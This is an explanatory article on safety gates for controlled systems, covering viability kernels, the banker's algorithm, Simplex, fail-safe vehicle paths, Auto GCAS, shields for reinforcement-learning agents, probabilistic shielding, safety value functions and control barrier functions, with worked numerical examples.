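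Suppose Z requests two more units. Granting them would leave 4 free. X could still finish, which would bring the total free to 5, but Y may need up to 6 more and Z up to 7. The algorithm can guarantee only that X will finish, so Z has to wait. A gate that checked only whether two units were free would have granted the request. If Z had requested one unit instead, 5 would be left free. X could finish, leaving 6 free, which is enough for Y. Once Y finished, 11 would be free, and Z would need at most 8, so the algorithm would grant the request.

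In operating systems, a state is called "safe" if the system can guarantee from there that every process finishes, which is what "recoverable" means here. A state can be "unsafe" in that sense without being deadlocked, and as NYU points out, all the processes may still finish if they need less than their declared maximums. The processes' requests are disturbances because the system does not choose them. In an unsafe state, no way of granting requests ensures that every process finishes under every possible series of requests.

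Refusing a request is harmless here because it leaves all the loans as they were. The state is therefore still recoverable, and the system can keep serving the processes in the order it found.

Checking an escape plan does not make the algorithm too strict. *The mathematics behind the Banker's Algorithm* (Dijkstra, 1982) proves that if the search gets stuck, no other order would have worked. The search gets stuck when every remaining process may need more units than would be free after all the processes on the finished list had returned theirs. If the remaining processes all ask for their maximum before returning anything, none of them can finish, whatever the system does. So the algorithm accepts exactly the states from which the system can guarantee that every process finishes. Because the search never has to go back and try a different order, it needs at most 210 comparisons for 20 processes,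 which have more than two billion billion possible orders.

Dijkstra's argument is a proof, so it needs no experiment, but it depends on the maximum need declared for each process. According to NYU, users often don't know how much a process will need. If they give a high figure to be careful, the system becomes strict, much like the simple rule. Equipment failures can also make a state unsafe, even when the system grants nothing. If two of the six free units in the example failed, 4 would be left. X could finish and leave 5 free, but Y might need 6 and Z might need 9.

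### Simplex and its recovery region

The same idea lets engineers run control software that they can't fully verify. Lui Sha's *Simplex architecture*, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers understand thoroughly. A decision module lets the complex controller run while the system is in the *recovery region*, a set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits. If the system is about to leave the region, the module switches to the simple controller.

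Engineers work out the recovery region in advance, so the module only has to test whether the state is in that region and doesn't have to simulate the fallback. They usually look for a region that the system never leaves under the simple controller, which makes the region control-invariant.

Consider a system whose deviation from its target is x. Each step doubles the deviation and adds a correction u:

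xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + uₙ, with u between −1 and 1.

The system fails if x goes above 10 or below −10. If x is above 1 or below −1, even the strongest correction leaves x farther from 0 than before, so the system eventually fails. The viability kernel therefore runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the simple controller applies u = −1.5x. This halves the deviation at every step, but the formula gives a correction larger than 1 when x is more than 2/3 from zero. If an engineer has proved the controller correct only where the formula stays within the limits, the recovery region runs from −2/3 to 2/3.

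If x is 0.5 and the complex controller proposes u = −0.2, the next state would be 0.8, which is outside the region. The module switches to the simple controller, which brings x down to 0.25. A gate based on the kernel would allow the proposal, because a full correction from 0.8 gives 0.6.

Sha tested the architecture on an inverted pendulum that people could control over the internet by submitting their own software, including versions with deliberate bugs. When control deteriorated, the system replaced the submitted software with the simple controller. The demonstration shows that switching can work on real equipment with unchecked software. It can't show that the pendulum would stay up forever, which depends on whether the model of the pendulum is accurate, whether the simple controller and the decision module are correct, and whether a fault could disable all the software at once.

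### Braking, circling and keeping pace

A robot's inevitable collision states are hard to identify exactly, because a gate would have to check every path the robot could follow over an unlimited time. Roboticists therefore test a short list of *evasive trajectories* and treat a state as an inevitable collision state if all of them lead to a collision.

Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari (2018), in *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation*, review the usual escape plans. Among fixed obstacles, a robot that can stop can brake. An aeroplane, which can't stop in the air, can circle. Near a moving obstacle, a robot can try to match the obstacle's velocity to keep the gap between them constant.

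Each of these manoeuvres suits some surroundings better than others. An aircraft that flies at 100 m/s and can accelerate sideways at 20 m/s² turns in a circle with a radius of v²/a = 500 metres, so it needs a clear space a kilometre across to circle. If its gate relies on circling, it can't enter a valley 800 metres wide, even if the valley is straight and opens onto a plain. Bouguerra and colleagues warn that a gate with a poor list of manoeuvres may reject most states, and nobody has a general method for choosing a good list.

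In their tests, they computed an approximation of the viability kernel for a simulated robot and let the robot choose only actions that kept it inside. The robot never broke a rule in seven scenarios, some with moving obstacles and some with limits on speed or visibility. The tests didn't compare lists. In Bouguerra and colleagues' earlier work, one simulated robot could use neither standard fallback, stopping or turning in a circle, and had to find its way through narrow corridors. The kernel doesn't depend on a choice of fallback, but it takes much more computation.

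Moving obstacles also make it harder to say where an escape plan may end, because a stopped robot is not permanently safe if something can drive into it. Bouguerra and colleagues could establish permanent safety in two special cases. In one, every obstacle eventually stops moving or leaves for good. In the other, the obstacles repeat the same movements, as revolving doors and lifts may do. If a robot's plan brings it back to the same state at the same point in the cycle, the robot can repeat the plan forever.

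Otherwise, designers often settle for a weaker guarantee. *Passive safety* guarantees only that the robot will be standing still if a collision happens. A stronger version also requires the robot to leave the other party enough time and room to avoid the collision. Both are useful around people, but a robot can satisfy either one and still be in a collision.

### Fail-safe paths for automated vehicles

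An automated car can't know what other road users will do, so *online verification* checks its path while it is driving. The car's planner proposes a path, and the verifier calculates all the places that other road users could occupy at each moment if they obeyed the traffic rules. It then looks for a *fail-safe path*, which follows the first part of the proposed path and then branches off to a safe stop without entering any of those places. If the verifier finds one, the car may drive the first part. If not, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous step.

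The escape plan also has to cover the time until the next decision. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², so it stops in 25 metres. The rear car can brake at 5 m/s² and makes a decision every half second. If the front car brakes just after a decision, the rear car travels 10 metres before it reacts and another 40 while it brakes. The rear car can keep its speed for the next half second only if the gap is now at least 10 + 40 − 25 = 25 metres.

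In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested such a verifier on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. They also paired it with a planner that ignored other road users, and the automated vehicle still executed only safe paths. This is strong evidence that the verifier doesn't depend on a sensible planner.

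The vehicle is guaranteed not to cause an accident while others obey the rules, but it could still be in one. If the front car in the example hit a concrete barrier and stopped instantly, the rear car would need a gap of 50 metres. Recorded traffic is also a limited test, since the people in a recording don't react to what the vehicle does.

### The ground-collision system on fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. Pilots can lose their sense of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or black out when a tight turn drains blood from the brain, and an unconscious pilot can't respond to an alarm. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes about half of all F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions.

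Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the system continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile, which it builds from elevation data stored on board. The pilot can fly normally until the predicted path touches the profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can also override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA.

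By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s (900 km/h) has to start this fallback about 650 metres above flat ground, if the roll takes one second. It loses about 180 metres during the roll. Gravity cancels roughly one of the five g, so the aircraft then pulls out along a curve with a radius of about 1,600 metres and loses another 470 metres. If it pulled 9 g instead, about 410 metres would be enough. The gentler fallback makes the gate intervene earlier, but a harder pull would put more strain on the pilot and the aircraft.

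Flight tests began in 2009 on an F-16D at Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to Lockheed Martin. Test crews choose their dives, so such tests provide less evidence about unusual situations than real emergencies do.

Auto GCAS entered service on F-16s in late 2014. In May 2016, a trainee pilot blacked out during air combat practice over the American Southwest. By the time the trainee woke to the instructor shouting "recover" over the radio, Auto GCAS had already started to roll the aircraft upright. Lockheed Martin counts this as a save, although the trainee also pulled up during the last part of the recovery.

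The official counts have grown slowly:

- AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020.
- Lockheed Martin now counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

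The F-16 count leaves out at least one save, of an F-22. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the jet was upside down and descending at about 600 mph when the system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level. When the recovery ended, the jet was about 2,600 feet above the ground.

These saves are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. For a rough comparison, *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) gives 34 cases between 1992 and 2004 in which a US Air Force F-16 flew into the ground, with 24 deaths. At that rate, about 15 more would have crashed between late 2014 and July 2020. AFRL counted 10 saves in that period. The numbers are of the same order, but the size of the fleet and the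 amount of flying had changed, and some F-16s didn't yet have the system.

A gate that takes the controls from a fighter pilot also has to avoid doing so unnecessarily. An older F-16 system only gave warnings, and Fighter Sweep reports that it produced nuisance alarms and false commands to pull up. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment partly to avoid interfering with low flying and combat training. The counts of saves don't include unnecessary fly-ups, so we can't tell from them how often the system is too strict. Thuloweit mentions that test crews were still trying out fixes for problems found in service.

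Other services have accepted the trade-off. The US Navy's Super Hornets already warn pilots about terrain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes the Navy saying an automatic system could have prevented several fatal crashes in the past two decades, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing one. The Marine Corps pushed for a similar system for older Hornets after seeing the Air Force's results, according to Naval Aviation News (2026).

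Even a perfect fly-up would not make an aircraft permanently safe. It gets the aircraft clear of the terrain, but the aircraft still has to land before its fuel runs out, and if it dives again, the system has to intervene again. The prediction also relies on GPS and stored terrain data. The rule covers only collisions with the ground, while collisions between aircraft caused about 24% of F-16 losses, according to AFRL. AFRL has developed a combined system for both dangers, but at the time of its report, that system still lacked a suitable data link between aircraft.

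The gate can also fail. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 that crashed in South Korea after part of its electrical system failed 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, the aircraft lost several essential systems, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the aircraft's position relative to the horizon. Investigators could not determine what caused the electrical failure.

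## What if the outcome of an action is uncertain?

The banker's algorithm has to allow for any request a process might make, and a fail-safe path has to allow for any legal move by another driver. Allowing for this uncertainty usually leaves fewer recoverable states.

If ice anywhere on the road can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s², the driver can count on only 4 m/s² at full braking. The driver then needs v²/8 metres to be sure of stopping, instead of v²/10. At 20 m/s, that is 50 metres instead of 40. A car travelling at that speed 45 metres from the wall may well stop in time, but it isn't guaranteed to.

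### The robust kernel and the invariance kernel

The *discriminating kernel*, also called the *robust kernel*, is the set of states that can be kept safe whatever disturbances occur. *A Summary of Recent Progress on Efficient Parametric Approximations of Viability* (Mitchell, 2015) also defines the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which every choice of actions keeps the system safe.

A gate is unnecessary in the invariance kernel, because no sequence of actions from there can lead to an unsafe state. For example, if a bath's overflow pipe can carry off more water than the taps can deliver, no setting of the taps can make the bath overflow. A car pointing at a wall is never in the invariance kernel, because the driver can always accelerate into the wall.

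Bertsekas's version of the backward recursion allows for disturbances, so it can compute the robust kernel. Nagumo's condition can also allow for them by requiring that each point on the boundary have at least one action that keeps the state from moving outward, whatever the disturbance.

Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, used this condition to build a gate for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. One controller steers the drone's position by setting the tilt that a second controller must produce, and it can set a tilt so steep that the second loses control. The gate confines the tilt and turning rates to an ellipsoid that the drone can stay inside under any disturbance up to a given size. The tilt stayed within its limit in three simulated flights, including one that started far from its target. The simulations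 covered only some of the possible disturbances, so the guarantee for the rest comes from the proof.

### Who moves first

A boat has to stay inside a channel 1 metre wide. Every minute, the pilot can move it up to 1 metre to either side, and a gust pushes it exactly 1 metre left or right.

If the pilot sees each gust before steering, they can steer 1 metre the other way and hold the boat on its line forever, so every position in the channel is recoverable. If they have to steer first, no position is recoverable, because the boat's two possible positions after the gust are 2 metres apart and can't both be inside the channel.

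In symbols, let C be the set that the system must stay in. A pilot who sees the disturbance w before choosing the action u needs

for every w, there is a u such that f(x, u, w) ∈ C.

A pilot who has to choose first needs

there is a u such that, for every w, f(x, u, w) ∈ C.

The second condition is stricter because the same u has to work for every w. The gate theorem uses this condition because a gate usually has to decide before the disturbance is known.

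The pilot also needs to see where the last gust left the boat. In a channel 3 metres wide, a pilot who steers before each gust can stay safe by aiming within half a metre of the centre line every minute. If the pilot had to choose all the steering in advance, no plan would be safe, because two gusts could leave the boat at either of two points 4 metres apart, which is more than the width of the channel.

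Mitchell assumes that the controller sees the current state and that the disturbance comes last, so it can depend on both the state and the action. A gate that is safe against every such disturbance is also safe against real wind, which doesn't respond to either. In continuous time, the order is harder to define, because the controller can react at once to the effect of a disturbance. The usual solution is to let the disturbance depend on the control's past and present values but not its future ones. According to Mitchell, this rarely matters outside artificial examples.

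### A game against the environment

If the system has finitely many states, we can draw them as a graph and treat the problem as a *safety game*. In each round, the gate chooses an action and the environment chooses one of the states that the action can lead to. The gate wins if the game never reaches a failure. The states from which the gate can win whatever the environment chooses form the *winning region*, which is the same set as the robust kernel.

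In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never run dry or fill up. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The backward recursion works as follows when the tank is nearly empty.

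| State | What can happen next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre, valve must stay closed for 1 more second | the tank can run dry | round 1 discards it |
| 2 litres, valve must stay closed for 2 more seconds | 1 litre, with 1 more second closed | round 2 discards it |
| 3 litres, valve open and free to close | closing can lead to 2 litres, with 2 more seconds closed | stays, but the valve must remain open |
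| 4 litres, valve open and free to close | closing leaves at least 1 litre after three seconds | stays, with either choice |

A next-state check would allow the valve to close at 3 litres, since at least 2 would be left a second later. Opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 99 in three seconds, but opening it at 94 could fill the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a solution with the same limits, which keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres and never opens it above 93. Their full game has 602 states, most of which are winning for the gate.

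In their version, the environment moves first in each round by choosing what the sensors show. The gate still can't see the next disturbance before acting, because the disturbance's effect appears only in the following round.

### Shields for learning agents

Computer scientists call a gate for a learning program a *shield*. To build one, they describe the rules and the possible behaviour of the environment as a safety game, solve the game, and store the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region. The shield can give the program a list of these actions before it chooses, or replace any action it chooses that isn't on the list. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that, for safety games, this construction gives a correct shield that interferes as little as possible.

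When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what the program should learn from it. Penalizing the program for the action it proposed teaches it to avoid that action, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the program instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, it may keep proposing the bad action. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

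In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

Building a shield long required expertise in formal verification. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) introduced software that computes shields for programs trained with standard tools. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without being caught by an opponent, which followed a fixed patrol route. The shield allowed for any move the opponent could make. Over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent, while the unshielded agent was still getting caught throughout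 training. These are early results on a small problem, and the software is still limited to small problems because it has to list every state individually.

### When outcomes are random

A robust gate treats a one-in-a-billion gust the same as an everyday one. If gusts can be arbitrarily strong, there may be no action that is safe against all of them, in which case the robust kernel is empty. A designer who knows how likely the outcomes are can instead require a high probability of safety.

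Let p_N(x) be the highest probability, over all ways of acting, that a system starting in x stays in the safe set for N steps. It can be computed backwards. With no steps left, p₀(x) is 1 if x is safe and 0 if it isn't. For a safe state x,

pₙ₊₁(x) = the largest average of pₙ(next state) that any available action gives,

where the average weights each possible next state by its probability. For an unsafe state, pₙ₊₁(x) is 0. A *probabilistic kernel* contains the states where p_N(x) is at least some chosen level, such as 99%.

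Small risks add up over many steps. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Steps | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If every action in every state carries at least this risk, the chance of surviving forever is zero, and no gate can change that. A permanent guarantee is possible only if the risk eventually disappears or shrinks fast enough. For example, a delivery robot may face some risk on every trip but none once parked in its garage. A system with finitely many states has a nonzero chance of staying safe forever only if it can reach a region where it can remain at no risk.

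Otherwise, the designer has to settle for a finite horizon. A guarantee of 99% safety over 1,000 steps doesn't cover the 1,001st step, and renewing it for another 1,000 steps allows another 1% risk. Even a finite guarantee can be demanding. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a Pac-Man task that limits risk to 1% over episodes of 1,000 steps, or about 1 in 100,000 per step if the risk is spread evenly.

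The 63% figure is also correct only if failures at different steps are independent. The chance of at least one failure over 1,000 steps could be as low as 0.1% if one hidden fault caused all the failures, and it would be 100% if no two failures could happen in the same run.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore compute an upper limit on risk that holds however the errors are related. In one of their examples, an agent is about to send an outside service text based on two messages. A classifier gives a 45% chance that the first message contains protected information and a 25% chance that the second does. A monitor that flags only messages above 50% would let both through. But the chance that at least one contains protected information is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%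 if they aren't.

### Risk per action and risk per run

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes an early shield for actions with random outcomes. The shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action and blocks those that are much riskier. The limit is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit could block them all.

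Pranger and Könighofer instead use a fixed threshold. They calculate an action's risk assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If every action exceeds the threshold, the shield allows the least risky ones.

Neither method limits the risk of a whole run. Suppose an agent can wait at no risk or take a gamble that fails 5% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. A shield with a 5% threshold approves the gamble every time, because it calculates the risk as if the agent will wait from then on. After 15 gambles, the chance of failure is about 54%.

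To limit the total, the gate must track the risks the agent has already taken. But Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no gate can always enforce such a limit and also leave every acceptable agent alone. In their argument, a coin toss sends a courier to bridge A or bridge B. Either bridge will collapse if the courier crosses it, but the courier can go around instead. The chance of a collapse must not exceed 50%.

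An agent that would cross only at A, or only at B, meets the limit, but one that would cross at either bridge is certain to cause a collapse. When the courier arrives at A and proposes to cross, the gate has no information about what the courier would have done at B. If the gate refuses, it interferes with the agent that would cross only at A. If it approves, it must refuse at B, which interferes with the agent that would cross only at B. When the limit is zero, there is no conflict, because no crossing is acceptable.

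A gate can still divide up the permitted risk, for example by allowing crossings at A but not at B. Heck and colleagues' online gate starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds choices the agent has proposed, as long as the worst agent it would then permit stays within the risk limit.

They tested several gates on a simulated delivery drone whose controller ignored safety. The table shows the results with a limit of 20%.

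| Gate | Chance of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Allows only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limits the extra risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online gate | 16.0% | 53.8% |

The gate that checked each action separately never intervened, even though the drone exceeded the limit. The online gate met the limit and allowed more than twice as many actions as the strictest gate. But when the limit was 5%, the online gate allowed only 25.4% of actions, which means that much of its advantage came from the higher limit.

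All these calculations need the probabilities of the outcomes, which designers rarely know exactly. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a range for each probability and guarantees safety even for the worst values in those ranges. When the ranges are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence. The agents earned more reward as the number of samples grew.

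### When the gate cannot see the whole state

So far, the current state has been known. If the sensors leave it uncertain, the gate has to check every state consistent with its past observations and actions, and accept an action only if it is safe for all of them.

Suppose a fallen tree blocks either the left or the right lane of a road, fog hides which one, and the car is too close to stop. Both states are recoverable if the driver knows which lane is blocked, because the car can swerve into the other. Without knowing, the driver needs one action that works in both states, as with the boat, and neither swerve does. The driver could have avoided this by slowing down earlier, so that the car could still stop once the tree came into view.

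Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, turn this into a shield. Let B be the set of states the system could be in, which they call the *belief support*. B is recoverable if a single policy, based only on what the agent observes, keeps the system safe whichever state in B it starts in. After an action and an observation, the set becomes B′, which contains every state that the action could have led to from B and that fits the observation. The shield allows an action only if B′ is recoverable for every observation that could follow.

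One of their examples is switching on a light, which is usually harmless but can be disastrous if there is a gas leak. If B includes a state with a leak, the shield must block the action. If a reliable gas detector then rules out a leak, B no longer includes those states, and the shield can allow the light to be switched on. An action that gathers information can therefore make other actions safe.

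This shield doesn't depend on how likely each state is, because it requires the chance of failure to be exactly zero. A 1% chance of a leak rules out the light just as a 50% chance does. The model only has to include every transition that can happen, since a missing one can make the shield unsafe. Extra transitions may make it too strict.

The main difficulty is the number of sets to consider. A system with 20 states has more than a million possible belief supports, and in the worst case the computation time grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) limits the size of the belief support to keep the calculation manageable.

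Carr and colleagues also tried giving the learning agent the belief support without a shield. This helped the agent learn, but it still made unsafe choices, because the belief support lists the states the system could be in now but doesn't identify which actions lead to a dead end.

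## Can a numerical safety score replace the set?

The gate described so far gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a state belongs to a set. Many gates compute a number instead. A number also shows how much safety margin is left, and a learning program can improve its estimate gradually. Whether the number can replace the set depends on what it measures.

### Two ways to score a state

Let g(x) be the system's current distance from failure, which is negative once the system has failed. For the car, this is the distance d to the wall. It is easy to measure, but it doesn't take the car's speed into account.

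The *safety value function*, V(x), is the smallest distance from failure that the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

V(x) = the largest value, over all plans, of the minimum of g(xₙ) over all n ≥ 0.

For a car heading towards the wall, the best plan is full braking, and the car is closest to the wall when it stops. Its value is therefore d − v²/10. A negative value shows how much more room the car would need to stop.

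| Speed towards the wall | Present distance | Safety value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1 m | 1 m |
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 10 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | −15 m |
| 30 m/s | 80 m | −10 m |

If a best plan exists, the viability kernel is exactly the set of states where V is at least zero. If V(x) is at least zero, the best plan from x never takes g below zero, so x is recoverable. Conversely, if x is recoverable, some plan never takes g below zero, so the best plan doesn't either, and V(x) is at least zero.

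The worst moment on a path is either now or later, which gives a recursive equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

If we start with V = g and apply the right-hand side n times, the states with non-negative scores are those in Kₙ, the set left after n rounds of the backward recursion. For systems with disturbances, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) defines the value under the worst disturbance.

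A gate that approves an action when V(f(x, u)) is at least zero makes the same decisions as one that uses the kernel. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation. Engineers call this approach *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. Solving the equation on a grid takes too long for systems with many variables.

### Why learning programs discount the future

Reinforcement learning can estimate the scores without the grid. After each step, the program adjusts its score for the state it just left, using its current score for the state it reached. The scores start as guesses, so this works only if repeated updates bring them closer to the correct values.

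The equation above doesn't ensure that. Suppose a system in state F can only stay in F, where its distance from failure is 1. The equation then reads V(F) = min{1, V(F)}, which holds for every value of V(F) up to 1. A program that starts with a guess of −100 will never change it, and the gate will treat a permanently safe state as one that can't be kept safe. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) notes that the calculation needs a specific starting guess, and removes that requirement by discounting the future.

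Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the version that many learning programs now use:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

We can think of the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the run continues after each step. Taking a maximum or minimum cannot widen the largest gap between two sets of guesses, and multiplying by γ narrows it, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. With γ = 0.9, the error in V(F) falls from 101 to 90.9, then to 81.8, and continues toward zero.

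Discounting makes distant failures count for less, so a state where failure is unavoidable can still get a positive score. Suppose g is 1 in every safe state and −1 after a failure, and the best the system can do is postpone failure until step k. Its discounted score is then 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive for every k from 7 upwards. The car at 159 metres and 40 m/s, which hits the wall in the eighth second of full braking, scores 0.14. The gate would let the car enter this state even though a crash is unavoidable, as would a gate with too short a lookahead. With γ = 0.99, the score is wrongly positive from k = 69 upwards. The sign becomes reliable only as γ approaches 1, so designers often raise γ during training, although errors in the learned score then shrink more slowly.

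*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) discounts differently. It multiplies the distance from failure k steps ahead by γᵏ and then takes the minimum. Because γᵏ is positive, multiplying by it never changes the sign of a distance, so a dead end always has a negative score. In a simulation of a car with constant speed and limited steering, the boundary where this score is zero closely matched the boundary for the undiscounted score.

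But if the horizon is infinite, every recoverable state scores exactly zero, because γᵏ shrinks even a large distance to zero as k grows. In the example above with γ = 0.9, a dead end 100 steps from failure scores about −0.00003, and a neural network could easily get the sign of such a small number wrong. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether learning with a neural network converges to the right answer.

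Learned scores can be badly wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained networks to predict whether a humanoid robot would fall or be hit by a ball under a given walking controller. One network used the discounted equation, which looks one step ahead. Another used the worst safety reading over a random number of steps, about 100 on average, then relied on its own estimate for the steps after that. The table shows how often each network gave a safe score to a state that led to failure.

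| Test | One step ahead | About 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 60% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushed | 45% | 20% |
| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 72% | 31% |

Discounting was probably not the main cause of the errors. A one-step version without discounting did about as badly in simulation, because each update passes information about a failure back by only one step. On the real robot, even a network trained on the outcomes of complete simulated runs missed 20% and 23% of these states, so some of the remaining error probably comes from differences between the simulation and the real robot.

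### Penalties for failure

Many learning programs learn an ordinary value function, which estimates total future reward, instead of a separate safety score. The designer subtracts a penalty from the reward when the system fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty is large enough that the best controller avoids failure from every recoverable state and earns as much reward as any safe controller can. They call the resulting value function a *safe value function*. Any larger penalty also works, so the designer doesn't have to find an exact figure.

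The penalty has to be large enough to outweigh discounting. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10 now but causes a failure 20 steps later, while the safe route earns nothing. If γ is 0.9, discounting reduces the penalty to about 12% of its size at the time of the choice. With a penalty of 50, the shortcut is still worth about 4, so the best controller takes it. With a penalty of 100, it is worth about −2. Massiani and colleagues note that designers often can't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, and that a very large one can make learning harder. The theorem also assumes that the program finds the exact value function.

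Rao and colleagues learn the reward and safety scores together and use the safety score to cap how much reward counts. Neural-network versions of their method had almost no violations in simulated tests, but the convergence proof covers only systems with finitely many states.

### Barrier functions

A gate that checks only the sign of V may not intervene until the last moment. A *control barrier function*, h, lets it intervene gradually. The states where h is zero or more form a set C inside the safe set. In every state in C, at least one available action must satisfy

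ḣ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the gate picks the one closest to the proposal. In many systems, finding the closest one is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

At the boundary, where h = 0, the inequality requires that h not decrease, which is Nagumo's condition. Inside C, h may decrease, but the maximum allowed rate shrinks as h approaches zero, so h never becomes negative.

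For the car, h = d − v²/10 is a barrier function. As in the calculation for Nagumo's condition, braking at b metres per second squared changes h at the rate −v + vb/5, which is zero under full braking, so the inequality always has a solution. Solving it for b gives the weakest braking that the gate accepts:

b ≥ 5 − 5αh/v.

At 20 m/s, the requirement is as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Minimum braking, α = 0.5 | Minimum braking, α = 2 |
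|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | none |
| 60 m | 20 m | 2.5 m/s² | none |
| 50 m | 10 m | 3.75 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | 4.4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

"None" means that the driver may even accelerate a little. A small α makes the gate intervene earlier and more gently than a large one does, but the gate protects the same set of states either way.

The formula for h is the car's safety value. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a gate can use a safety value function V in the same way as a barrier function. This works because the best action never lowers V. Barrier functions that engineers build in other ways usually cover only part of the kernel.

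### Mistaking the safety rule for a barrier

The safety rule for the car is d ≥ 0, but setting h = d doesn't work because the resulting inequality doesn't depend on the action. The distance d changes at the rate −v whatever the driver does with the pedals, and braking affects that rate only as the car slows. With α = 1, the inequality becomes v ≤ d. At 25 metres and 20 m/s, which is a dead end, the gate would approve every action, including full acceleration. Once the car is closer than 20 metres at that speed, the gate would reject every action.

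The distance has *relative degree two*, because the action directly affects only its second derivative. The usual remedy is to treat αd − v as a second score and apply a barrier condition to it. Braking affects this score at once, but the remedy can still fail because braking force is limited.

With α = 1 in both conditions, the gate requires b ≥ 2v − d. At 20 m/s and 39 metres, it accepts braking at 1 m/s², although even full braking can no longer stop the car in time. At 35 metres, it requires full braking. At 34 metres, it requires 6 m/s², which the brakes can't deliver, so the quadratic program has no solution.

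This gate would work if the brakes were unlimited. Some definitions, including the one in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025), allow actions of any size, so a function can meet the definition and still fail on a real machine. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, setting α to 0.25 in the second score would solve the problem, because braking at 5 m/s² would always be enough. But at 20 m/s the car would have to be at least 80 metres from the wall, which is twice its stopping distance.

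Limits on steering cause the same error. A vehicle that can't stop, and whose tightest turn has a radius of 6 metres, needs 6 metres to turn parallel to a long wall straight ahead. If it could turn on the spot, it could recover from any position in front of the wall.

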